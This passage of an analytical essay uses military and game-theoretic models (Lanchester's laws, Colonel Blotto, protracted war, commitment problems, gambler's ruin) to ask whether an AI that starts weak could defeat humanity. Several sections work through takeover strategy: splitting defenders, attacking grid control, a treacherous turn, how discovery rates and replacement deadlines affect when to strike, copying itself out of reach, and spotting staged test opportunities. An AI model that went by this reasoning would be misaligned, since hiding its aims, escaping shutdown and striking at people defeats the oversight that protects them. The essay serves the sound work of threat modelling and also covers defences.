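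Suppose 100 units face 300. The larger force has a strength of 300², or 90,000. If each of the 100 is q times better, the smaller force has a strength of q × 100², so q must be 9 for an even chance. If the 300 instead arrive as three separate groups of 100, and the smaller force can fight each group in turn with everything it has left, each group has a strength of 10,000, for a total of 30,000, so a q of 3 is enough.

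With a q of 4, the 100 would lose to the 300 fighting together, and about 224 of the 300 would survive. The 100 would beat the three groups one at a time, with 87 left after the first fight, 71 after the second and 50 after the third. Soldiers call this defeat in detail. In general, splitting a force into N groups that fight one after another divides its strength by N. The smaller side gains only if it stays together. If both sides split and fight identical battles at the same time, the result doesn't change.

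Titotal's idle rook in the corner was a mild version of this.

### Where the square law stops

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy and is fighting the whole time. In a narrow pass, where soldiers can only fight one against one, most of the larger force has to wait. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes the same contrast between animals that fight a series of duels, in which individual ability may decide the outcome, and animals that gang up on isolated opponents. In a series of duels, a force's strength is its quality times its numbers, without squaring the numbers. The 100 then need a q of only 3 even if the 300 stay together, so choosing the pass helps them as much as splitting the enemy would.

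A larger force also loses the extra advantage of its numbers when it doesn't know exactly where its targets are and has to fire into a general area. MacKay shows that the strength of a force firing this way is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy is spread, so an enemy that hides across ten times as much ground cuts that strength to a tenth.

MacKay also considers a small, excellent force facing a huge one that can't use all its units at once. Suppose 100 units face 10,000, and at first only one of the 10,000 can attack each of the 100 at a time. Under the square law, the 100 would have to be 10,000 times better to match the larger force. In MacKay's version, units 500 times better destroy about 92% of the larger force while losing half their own number. The surviving 50 would then beat the remaining 820 or so even if all of them could fight at once.

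### What happened in real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) gives the results of Stymfal's (2022) reanalysis of that battle, *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*. The square law explained 99% of the variation in the data, but two rival laws explained 90% and 94%, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the square law over its rivals. At Kursk, where German and Soviet forces fought in 1943, none of the basic laws fitted the daily casualties well.

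Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data did not fit the law when the campaign was treated as a single battle. They did fit when it was treated as three consecutive battles, with new parameter values every six or seven days, but they also fit a model in which casualties stayed constant regardless of the size of the forces.

*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) examined 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44. Fain estimated an exponent that should be 0 if strength grows with the square of numbers, as the square law holds, and 1 if it grows in proportion to numbers. Her estimate was −0.59, and an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had also found negative values. Taken literally, negative values would mean that troops become deadlier as they lose men. The ratio of forces predicted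 the winner poorly in both sets of battles. When Fain replaced numbers with a measure of combat power that also covered terrain, weather, defensive position and sometimes morale and leadership, the exponent rose to 0.47, although the correlation was still weak.

Christopher Lawrence, a military historian, listed nine such tests in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016). None of them established the square law for land warfare, and he adds that Lanchester did not expect it to apply there. Seven of the nine analyse Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so the tests are not fully independent. Even so, after these results there is no good reason to treat the ninefold quality figure as a prediction.

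The evidence supports the idea behind defeat in detail better than it supports the formula. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, found that in battles of the American Civil War the ratio of losses depended on how many troops each side effectively engaged, and that soldiers who never got into action made little difference. If that holds more widely, R, humanity's lead in resources, should count only what people can use where the AI is fighting, so an army would add little to R if the AI were committing bank fraud.

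### Colonel Blotto

The second model is the game now called Colonel Blotto, which the French mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more to a field wins it, and each player tries to win as many fields as possible. A predictable player is easy to beat, so good players choose their allocations partly at random.

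The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and three or more fields in 2006. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, built on that solution. Let a be the weaker force divided by the stronger, and n the number of equally valuable fields. If both sides play as well as possible, the weaker side's average share of the fields is

a/2, if a is at least 2/n

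2/n − 2/(an²), if a is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n

For 100 against 300, a is 1/3, which gives these results:

| Number of fields | Fields the 100 win on average | Share of all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 16% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 16.7% |

With three fields, the stronger side puts 100 on each and wins them all, since a tie at 100 goes to the stronger side. With four, it can't put 100 on every field. With six, it sends a random amount between 0 and 100 to each field, averaging 50. The weaker side abandons each field with probability two thirds and fights for the others with the same average force of 50. On average, it wins half the fields it fights for, which is a sixth of the total.

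People seem to find this strategy on their own. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), players with fewer resources sent nothing to some fields, while players with more resources covered every field.

The weaker side therefore has a reason to open new fields. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which players can add battlefields before dividing their forces. The weaker player added fields once the inequality between them passed a certain threshold, and the stronger player never did. But in the table, going from three fields to six saves the 100 from total defeat, while going from six to twelve doesn't raise their share. Extra fields would let an AI with few resources win at least one, but that is far short of winning most of them.

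Knowing where the other side has sent its units can help more. Suppose the stronger side has sent 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 units to six fields. A weaker side that knew this could send 11, 21 and 41 units to the three most lightly defended fields and win half of the six, with 27 units to spare. Without that knowledge, it would expect to win one. The stronger side gains from spying too. If it knew that the weaker side had split its 100 units evenly between two fields, it could win all six with 106 of its 300 units.

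The weaker side may also know more about which fields matter most. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) models a weaker player who has better information about what each field is worth. The information improves that player's result, but with only two fields it never makes up for having less force. With four fields, a side with 300 units can put 150 on each of the two fields worth most on average, and a side with 100 units can't take either. With five or more fields, this strategy no longer guarantees that the side with 300 units does at least as well as the side with 100, but the better-informed side wouldn't necessarily win.

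### Which fields each side would want

The evidence on hacking and persuasion suggests that an AI would do best in digital, financial and persuasive contests, where it doesn't need factories or soldiers. Its opponents would also be divided there, because a company under attack normally relies on its own security staff, and other companies may not hear about the attack until later. The AI could then fight humanity one company at a time, as the 100 fought the 300.

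Lanchester's model probably understates the benefit, because it assumes that the winner loses some of its force in every fight. An AI that breaks into a network doesn't usually lose anything it needs for the next attempt, though each attempt could reveal the AI's existence.

People would do best in contests over hardware, electricity and force. A utility can cut power to a data centre without understanding the program running there. People already own and guard the power lines and buildings, while the AI might have no bodies to send there.

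Unlike the fields in Colonel Blotto, the fields in a contest between AI and humanity depend on one another. A side that is losing a contest over software can end it if that side controls the electricity. So neither side would have to win most of the fields if it could hold one that all the others depended on. If an AI broke into the computers that control the power grid, it would be using its strength in software to take some control of electricity, where people were strong.

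### The missile and its target

Titotal relied on this physical advantage in the remark about outthinking a missile, and also assumed that people would catch the AI early, while they could still reach its servers.

One of titotal's readers doubted they would. "Detecting deceit is a battle of brains", the reader wrote, and a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. By the time people knew there was a fight, the AI would already have made sure it would win, escaped, or found a way to scramble the missile's guidance. Another reader imagined the AI launching the missile and leaving people no time to think.

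The missile is useful only if people have noticed the opponent and know where to aim. But the first reader assumes that the AI would make no revealing mistake while it was weak, which is a much stronger claim than saying that detection is hard. Until the AI had secured itself, one mistake could expose it if people understood what they were seeing.

A government attacked by AI might not know who is attacking it. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of the main things they needed to do before they could shape an international response. A government that blamed another country might aim its missiles at the wrong enemy.

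Even a government that had identified the AI might have more than one target. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, as Vox reported, and a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it had access to. The people hunting it would then be firing blindly, in Lanchester's sense. But a large model needs suitable hardware, so the AI couldn't run on every computer it reached.

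### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined for RAND what the United States could do after this had happened. He assumed an AI that threatened people on a catastrophic scale, had already spread around the world or soon would, and might be able to keep going without human maintenance. He looked for responses that could reach the whole world and that the US could carry out alone at short notice. That ruled out cutting the power to particular data centres. It also ruled out missile strikes on power stations or computing centres, because they would be hard to carry out globally.

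The most violent of the three options he studied is to explode nuclear warheads above the atmosphere. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing centres may have similar protection. One explosion would produce at least three quarters of the full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

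The pulses could also wreck power grids and communications that people needed to survive and keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the pulses might harm people more than the AI. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons.

The second option is to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. The US could try to do this in three ways:

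- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which routes lead where. If all the largest providers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US would have to control nearly all of these companies, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. That makes this approach more practical. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
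- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

Each of these would badly damage services that depend on the internet, including finance, public safety and infrastructure control, but none would destroy the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

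The last option is to use other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI scrounged for computers, so people's greater resources would help them even in a digital fight. But to keep the hunter under control, its makers might have to restrict it so much that it lost. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but he calls them highly speculative.

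Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be effective, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. The study is strong evidence against relying on a last-minute global response. It doesn't test titotal's scenario, because it starts after the AI has escaped the places where people could easily strike it. Vermeer expects that if authorities could identify specific targets, something like cutting power to a cluster of data centres would work better than a nuclear pulse.

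### Who gets to choose

People choose first, because they decide where an AI runs, what it can connect to and who can switch it off. They can also strengthen the fields where they expect to be attacked. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, the same defences would work against a hostile state or company using one. That would be a large benefit, but it depends on defenders succeeding on the digital field, where the AI would probably be strongest.

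Once an AI is acting against people without their knowledge, it can choose where to fight. It can pick which network, bank or employee to target, and the resources people have elsewhere don't help them. If people discover the AI while it still runs in a few known data centres, they can take back the choice by cutting the power. The handicap argument is strongest then, because the AI would have to fight over electricity and buildings while having almost none of either.

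That chance could disappear quickly if the AI copied itself widely. People would still own most of the world's power stations and chips, but they could no longer cut off the AI's access to them without losing their own. If the AI couldn't maintain the hardware, it would still depend on people to do so, and they might be able to weaken it region by region. They would need to know which regions it was in and to have agreed beforehand who would turn off the power.

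## Can an AI that starts weak afford to wait?

A chess player who starts without a queen has to play at that disadvantage, but an AI that starts with few resources could put off the conflict by behaving well and making itself useful until it was stronger. One of titotal's readers doubted that a weak AI would go to war with humanity, since even a person in its place could think of a better plan.

Soldiers have long used protracted strategies, avoiding decisive battle while weak in order to survive until the balance of strength changes.

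### Fabius and Mao

The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC and badly defeated two Roman armies. The Romans then gave command to Quintus Fabius Maximus, who refused to fight a pitched battle. He followed Hannibal at a distance, kept to high ground and attacked the men Hannibal sent out for food. Many Romans thought this cowardly. In 216 BC, after Fabius's term had ended, they sought a decisive battle at Cannae and lost most of the largest army Rome had ever fielded. They went back to Fabius's methods, and Hannibal left Italy in 203 BC without having taken Rome.

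Delay can also help the side with more resources. Fabius was weaker than Hannibal only on the battlefield. Hannibal was the better general, but Rome had far more men to call on. Fabius avoided pitched battles, where Hannibal's skill counted most. In the handicap argument, Fabius's position corresponds to humanity's.

The Chinese Communist leader Mao Zedong (1938), in *On Protracted War*, planned a similar war for China, which Japan had invaded the year before. He expected three stages:

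| Stage | Japan | China | China's main way of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks | Defends and gives up ground | Mobile warfare by regular troops |
| 2 | Tries to hold what it has taken | Wears Japan down and prepares to attack | Guerrilla warfare |
| 3 | Retreats | Counter-attacks | Mobile warfare, with more attacks on fixed positions |

Mao expected the second stage to be the most painful and to decide the war. China would catch up with Japan and then overtake it during this stage if China grew stronger, Japan's difficulties increased and other countries gave more help. Until the balance changed, he saw no basis for seeking decisive battles.

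Mao thought that weakness alone does not make a war long, because large countries often annex small ones. China could hold out because it was huge and Japan was short of men and materials. He had said in 1936 that China would be far from defeated even if Japan occupied areas with 100 to 200 million people.

The war was as long as Mao predicted, but he had planned for Chinese forces to drive Japan out, and they had not done so when it surrendered in 1945. By then the United States had destroyed Japan's navy and bombed its cities, and the Soviet Union had attacked its army in Manchuria. Of Mao's conditions, foreign help contributed the most to Japan's defeat.

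A side that waits has to survive the early attacks, find a refuge its enemy can't easily reach and get support. It also has to gain strength relative to its enemy as time passes. Hannibal survived in Italy for about 15 years, but he received few reinforcements and Rome could keep raising new armies.

### How often the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong countries usually have other commitments, and kept the wars in which the ratio was still at least five to one. A country could therefore count as much stronger with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. The weaker side won nearly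 30% of these wars.

Arreguín-Toft classified each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army. An indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians. He predicted that the stronger side would win quickly if both sides used the same type of strategy. If they used different types, he predicted that the weaker side would tend to win, because the stronger side would misdirect its power and the war would drag on.

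| | Same type of strategy | Different types |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, roughly | 148 | 22 |
| Weaker side's win rate | 24% | 63% |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

The numbers of wars follow from the shares he gives for each 50-year period. The 63% represents only about 14 wins in 22 wars, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 80%. About 35 of the weaker sides' 50 or so wins came in wars where both sides used the same type of strategy, so the theory leaves most of their wins unexplained.

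Some of his coding decisions also favor his theory. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes long wars look better for the weaker one. He also classed a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing was working. He therefore used signs of failure to help identify a strategy he expected to fail.

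Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the two sides' forces moved sharply towards equality, which are the ones that came closest to what Mao intended. This is the data's biggest limitation for judging the prospects of an AI that hopes to grow stronger, because we can use the data to estimate how often a weak side outlasts a strong one, but not how often it catches up.

### Wars that only one side has to win

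Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had given a different explanation. When a great power fights a distant insurgency, the insurgents cannot invade its homeland. They are fighting for survival, while the great power has to weigh the war against taxes, welfare and the lives of its soldiers. If the insurgents can avoid defeat and keep inflicting losses, opposition at home will eventually force the great power to leave.

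At the height of the war in Vietnam, the United States had less than a quarter of 1% of its population there. France gave up Indochina after losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu, which involved only 3% of the French troops in the region. Both countries had more soldiers they could send, but by Mack's account they had lost the political support to do so.

Arreguín-Toft objected that great powers sometimes care intensely about distant wars, and that Mack couldn't explain why some of these wars end quickly. He also pointed out that weaker sides have won more often over time. If unequal power produces unequal resolve, their win rate for a given gap in power should have stayed about the same.

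Mack's explanation would not help an AI against people who believed they were fighting for survival. He makes this exception himself for European settlers in Africa, and humanity would be in their position. A distant government could leave a colony, but settlers who had broken away from that government had nowhere to retreat to politically. Mack expected them to be more formidable enemies because almost nothing would restrain their use of force.

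However, people have to know that their survival is at stake. If an AI's activities looked like ordinary fraud or hacking, shutting down data centres would seem an expensive response to a limited problem, and businesses that relied on them would object. Mack's mechanism could then protect the AI as long as the threat seemed small.

Arreguín-Toft's account of guerrilla warfare applies better to an AI that starts weak. Guerrillas need a refuge and a population that supports them, and they do badly against an enemy willing to destroy both. In the 19th century the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, attacked Russian columns and vanished into the forests of Chechnya. Russia cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the Murids' mountain strongholds by 1859.

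People might feel no moral restraint about deleting an AI. But if it had spread widely, removing it would mean disabling computers and networks they depend on, and Vermeer's study of nuclear electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns shows how much they would lose by doing that.

### The treacherous turn

Guerrillas have to fight while they are weak. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI could avoid this through a "treacherous turn", in which it cooperates with people while it is weak, then turns against them once it is strong enough to win.

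On this plan, the AI's opponents sustain its protracted strategy by housing, powering and improving it, because they don't know that they have an opponent. Bostrom concluded that good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of good aims. Christiano's AI that tampers only when nobody will find out presents the same problem.

But the plan is hard to carry out. The AI has to keep the same aims throughout, behave consistently in every test, and judge correctly when it is strong enough. People can make that judgement harder by staging false opportunities, such as an unguarded password or a monitoring system that appears to be off. If the AI acts on one, it reveals itself. It is less likely to be discovered if it suspects that every opportunity is a test, but then it will also pass up some real ones.

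The AI also has to wait until it no longer needs human labour or can be sure of getting it. If it disabled humanity while people still ran the power stations and made its replacement chips, it would soon fail too. It may therefore be able to win a fight well before it could survive afterwards.

### Discovery and replacement

Each month the AI waits gives people another chance to discover its aims. If that chance is h every month, the chance that the aims stay hidden for n months is (1 − h)^n.

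| Monthly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the real rate, but the table shows that small differences in it have a large effect over a few years. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a long wait much riskier.

Whether the AI should wait also depends on how fast its prospects improve. Say it would have a 10% chance of winning today and a 60% chance in two years, and discovery would mean defeat. If the monthly chance of discovery is 5%, it has a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years, so waiting gives it about an 18% chance of winning, which is better than acting now. If the monthly chance of discovery is 10%, waiting gives it only about a 5% chance of winning. The break-even point is a discovery rate of about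 7% a month.

Waiting one more month is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − h), where h is the risk of discovery during that month. At a 5% risk, a 10% chance has to rise to about 10.5%, and an 80% chance to about 84%. A very weak AI therefore has little to lose by waiting, and less than one that is already likely to win.

The risk would vary from month to month, depending on what the AI does. A system that only did its job would give people little to notice, but it would gain only what they chose to give it. Stealing money or copying itself to other computers would help it grow faster but would also leave more evidence.

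The risk of discovery also grows with the number of hostile systems. If ten systems each had an independent 1% chance of being discovered each month, the chance that all ten stayed hidden for two years would be about 9%. Finding one would give people a reason to look for the rest, and if the systems were copies of the same model, people would know what to look for.

An AI that waits can also lose even if nobody discovers it. Developers retrain their systems for ordinary commercial reasons, and this might change an AI's aims by accident. If each month there were a 4% chance of retraining changing the AI's aims and a 1% chance of someone discovering it, the AI would have only about a 30% chance of lasting two years undiscovered and with its aims intact.

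The prospect of being replaced by a newer system sets a firmer deadline for an AI that waits. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had two more capable successors within five months of its release. A replaced system may lose its access to computers and users, and its successor may have different aims or be better at catching it. The old system could try to influence how people trained the new one, or copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach, but people might detect either attempt.

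Time may favour AI in general without favouring any particular AI. A system that expects to be retrained or replaced within months might have to act against humanity while it is still weak. Its attempt would probably be easier to defeat, and a failed attempt would warn people about other systems. A short deadline could also provoke attempts that a system with more time would never have made.

### Why a rising side cannot promise restraint

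Both sides might do better to make a deal. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there is usually a way to divide it that would leave each better off than fighting. But rational states may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep the deal, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

In one of Fearon's cases, one side is about to become stronger. It can promise generous terms today, but no higher authority can stop it from demanding better terms for itself once it is stronger. The other side may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

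Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for this. Suppose that war destroys a share d of what is at stake and that the rising side's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of defeating an AI this year and a 40% chance from next year on, and that war would destroy 20% of everything (these numbers are invented). By fighting now, people can expect 90% of the remaining 80%, or 72% of the original total. If they wait, the AI can demand what it would expect to get from a war next year, which is 60% of 80%, or 48%, leaving people with 52%.

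Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 80% for people and 20% for the AI than with a war this year, from which the AI could expect only 8%. But people know the AI could get 48% next year by threatening to fight, so they have little reason to trust its promise to settle for 20%. War could therefore break out even if neither side is mistaken about the other or wants war for its own sake.

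A slow shift in power would remove a reason to fight, but people would still end up weak. If humanity's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year instead of 50 at once, people would lose about 4% of the total by waiting a year and 20% by fighting, so this reasoning wouldn't favour war in any year. After ten years, though, they would be as weak as if the drop had been sudden, and the AI could demand 48%.

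The pattern has some support from history. Fearon reports that German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and that this made them more willing to risk war. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise ten years later. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, and he expects such fears usually to combine with other causes, such as uncertainty about an opponent's strength.

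The same reasoning could lead people to fight one another before an AI had turned against anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that the risk of one state attacking a rival before the rival succeeds is significant.

Both humanity and an AI could have a reason to act early, because each could expect its position to weaken. Humanity's position would weaken if AI systems kept gaining abilities and responsibilities, and a particular AI's would weaken if people monitored it better or replaced it with a more capable system.

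Surprise makes a deal even harder to reach. Powell shows that an advantage to striking first works like a shift in power, because a side that negotiates gives the other a chance to attack. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, no deal is safe once a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. The treacherous turn relies on surprise, so the gap could easily be that large.

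### Could a bargain hold?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and misaligned AI systems would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. People could switch off or retrain an AI whenever they liked, so it would have little to lose by attacking. Knowing that, people would have more reason to switch it off.

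Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They think a right to humane treatment, like the protections some animals have, would do little to keep people safe. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small trades. Cheating on any one trade would gain little and jeopardize all the later ones, so both sides would have a continuing reason to keep the peace. The argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

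An AI that could openly earn and keep something would have less to gain from a risky attack, so it could be under less pressure to act before its deadline. It might also have some reason to reveal aims it would otherwise hide.

But repeated trade keeps the peace only while neither side can eliminate the other. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Threatening to stop cooperating after a betrayal doesn't deter it, because the victim will be dead. An AI that could disable humanity in one surprise attack would not need to worry about losing future trade, unless it still needed something only people could provide.

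Property could also change the balance of power. Fearon notes that states often bargain over territory that would strengthen whoever held it, so one concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Powell finds that this need not cause war if each concession shifts power only a little. War becomes a danger when power shifts at once by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Selling an AI a chip factory and the power station that supplies it might shift power that much, while paying it for a week's work would shift power far less.

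Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. An AI could accept limits on its computing power, or leave its hardware where people could switch it off. Developers could also increase its abilities in small steps, which by Powell's reasoning would make a deal easier to keep. These measures would require people to check what the AI had and what it could do, but an AI that was good at hiding its aims might also be good at hiding its abilities.

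People would also have to make believable promises. An AI would have little reason to trust a contract with developers who could retrain it whenever they liked. But if developers gave up the right to retrain it, they would lose one of their best ways of correcting an AI that had lied to get the contract.

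## Do small advantages grow into dominance?

An AI that puts off a conflict gains from the delay only if it grows faster than the people around it. Chess is a poor guide to growth because material on a chessboard hardly ever increases. But an owner of money, computers or factories can reinvest the income to get more of them, so a small advantage could in principle compound until one side owned nearly everything.

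### A slightly loaded coin

The simplest model of this is a gambling problem called gambler's ruin. Two players bet the same stake, round after round, until one of them has all the money. The first player starts with i of the N stakes in the game, wins each round with probability p and loses it with probability q, which is 1 − p. That player's chance of ending up with everything is

P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

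To derive this, write P(i) for the chance of winning from i stakes. After the next round the player will have either one stake more or one fewer, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra stake adds q/p times as much to the chance of winning as the stake before it. The chance is 0 with no stakes and 1 with all N, and adding up the increases gives the formula. If p is one half, every stake adds the same amount, so the chance with i stakes is i/N.

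Suppose a player has 1% of all the money and wins 51% of the rounds, which on the Elo scale is a lead of seven points. The result depends heavily on how many stakes that 1% is worth:

| Chance of winning each round | 1% is one stake | 1% is ten stakes | 1% is a hundred stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.08% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

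A player who has a 51% chance of winning each round but only one stake goes broke in the first round 49% of the time, before the small edge has had any chance to matter. Each additional stake cuts the risk of ruin by about 4%. With 17 stakes, the player has about an even chance against a much richer opponent, and with a hundred, the player can survive long runs of bad luck.

Smaller bets make a player with an edge less likely to go broke, but they also make the game longer. Suppose a player starts with 1% of the total resources and has a 51% chance of winning each round. The game lasts about 150 rounds on average if the player bets that whole starting amount each round, 16,000 if each bet is a tenth of it, and 486,000 if each bet is a hundredth. A game of 486,000 rounds would take less than six days at one round a second, but more than 1,300 years at one round a day. An AI could play far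 more rounds in the same time by hacking than by building factories.

### What the richer player can do

The 98% figure depends on all the bets being small, the edge lasting and the rounds being independent. A richer opponent could try to change any of these conditions.

Raising the stakes is the obvious way to counter a small advantage. If every round were played for as much as the poorer player had, the chance that the player with the advantage would win everything would fall from 98% to about 1.1%, barely higher than in a fair game. Cutting the power to every data centre an AI was using would be a bet of this size. The AI would do better in thousands of small contests with separate companies, where no single loss could ruin it.

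The opponent could also learn. If the poorer player's edge disappeared once it had doubled its money from 1% to 2% of the total, the game would be fair from then on, and the player would have a 2% chance of winning the rest. If the opponent learned enough to win 51% of the rounds, that chance would be almost zero.

Finally, a single event might end the whole game. Suppose each round carried a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would lose everything, for instance because people discovered what it was doing. The AI would have about a 60% chance of surviving 486,000 rounds. If the risk were one in 10,000, it would almost certainly lose. A hidden weakness also means the rounds aren't independent. Anyone who knew the cyclic attack, for example, could beat KataGo again and again.

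### Growing and being copied

In gambler's ruin, one player's gain is always the other's loss. An economy can grow, so one party can also increase its share simply by growing faster. Suppose a party with 1% of all resources grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After t years, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1.30/1.03)^t

This ratio reaches 1 after about 20 years. By then the party is roughly 180 times its original size, and the rest of the world has grown by about 80%.

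Now suppose the others copy its methods after a few years and grow just as fast from then on. Its share stays wherever it was when they caught on:

| Years before the others copy it | Share at which it stops |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 52% |

A tenfold advantage in growth rate therefore achieves little if it lasts only five years. But a head start of a given length matters more when growth is faster. To go from 1% to parity during a one-year head start, a party would have to grow about a hundredfold, doubling about every eight weeks. No economy has grown nearly that fast. Software can spread that fast if there are computers to run it, but the supply of computers cannot grow at that rate.

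### Why the poor may fight harder

Neither model lets the two sides decide how hard to fight. Economists study that choice with a contest success function, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe as giving the chances of winning and losing for each amount of effort the contestants make. In a common version, the first side's chance is

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

F₁ and F₂ are the resources that each side puts into fighting, and m is the decisiveness parameter. A side that puts in twice as much as its rival wins 67% of the time when m is 1 and 89% of the time when m is 3. The formula can also represent each side's share of a prize.

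The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) used this function in *The Paradox of Power*. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting decides how they split everything both have produced. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often gains ground on the richer side because it has more reason to fight. It gives up only a little production of its own and stands to win part of the richer side's much larger output. To fight more, the richer side would have to give up production that it would mostly get to keep.

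In the simplest case, each unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of output. If m is 1 and the poorer side has at least a quarter of the resources, both sides spend the same amount on fighting and have equal incomes. If the poorer side has less than a quarter, it spends everything on fighting, and its share of the output is the square root of its share of the resources, so a side with 1% of the resources gets 10% of the output.

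Higher values of m change the result. In this table, the poorer side has 1 unit out of 100 and spends it on fighting, while the richer side spends whatever leaves it best off:

| Decisiveness, m | Richer side's spending on fighting | Poorer side's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9% |

The poorer side gains ground until m reaches about 3.6, and loses it above that. In a very decisive contest, the richer side can win nearly everything with only modest spending, so its advantage grows.

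Skill also matters more in decisive contests. If the poorer side is an AI and each unit of its effort is four times as effective, its share doubles from 10% to 20% at an m of 1 and triples from 1.4% to 4.3% at an m of 3.

The paradox depends on the richer side caring only about its income. People who thought they were fighting for survival would put more units into fighting than the table shows. At an m of 1, they would have to commit all 99 of their units to hold the AI to 1%. At an m of 3, ten units would hold an equally skilled AI to 0.1%. Humanity would therefore have enough resources to crush a weak opponent in a decisive contest, provided it recognised the contest in time.

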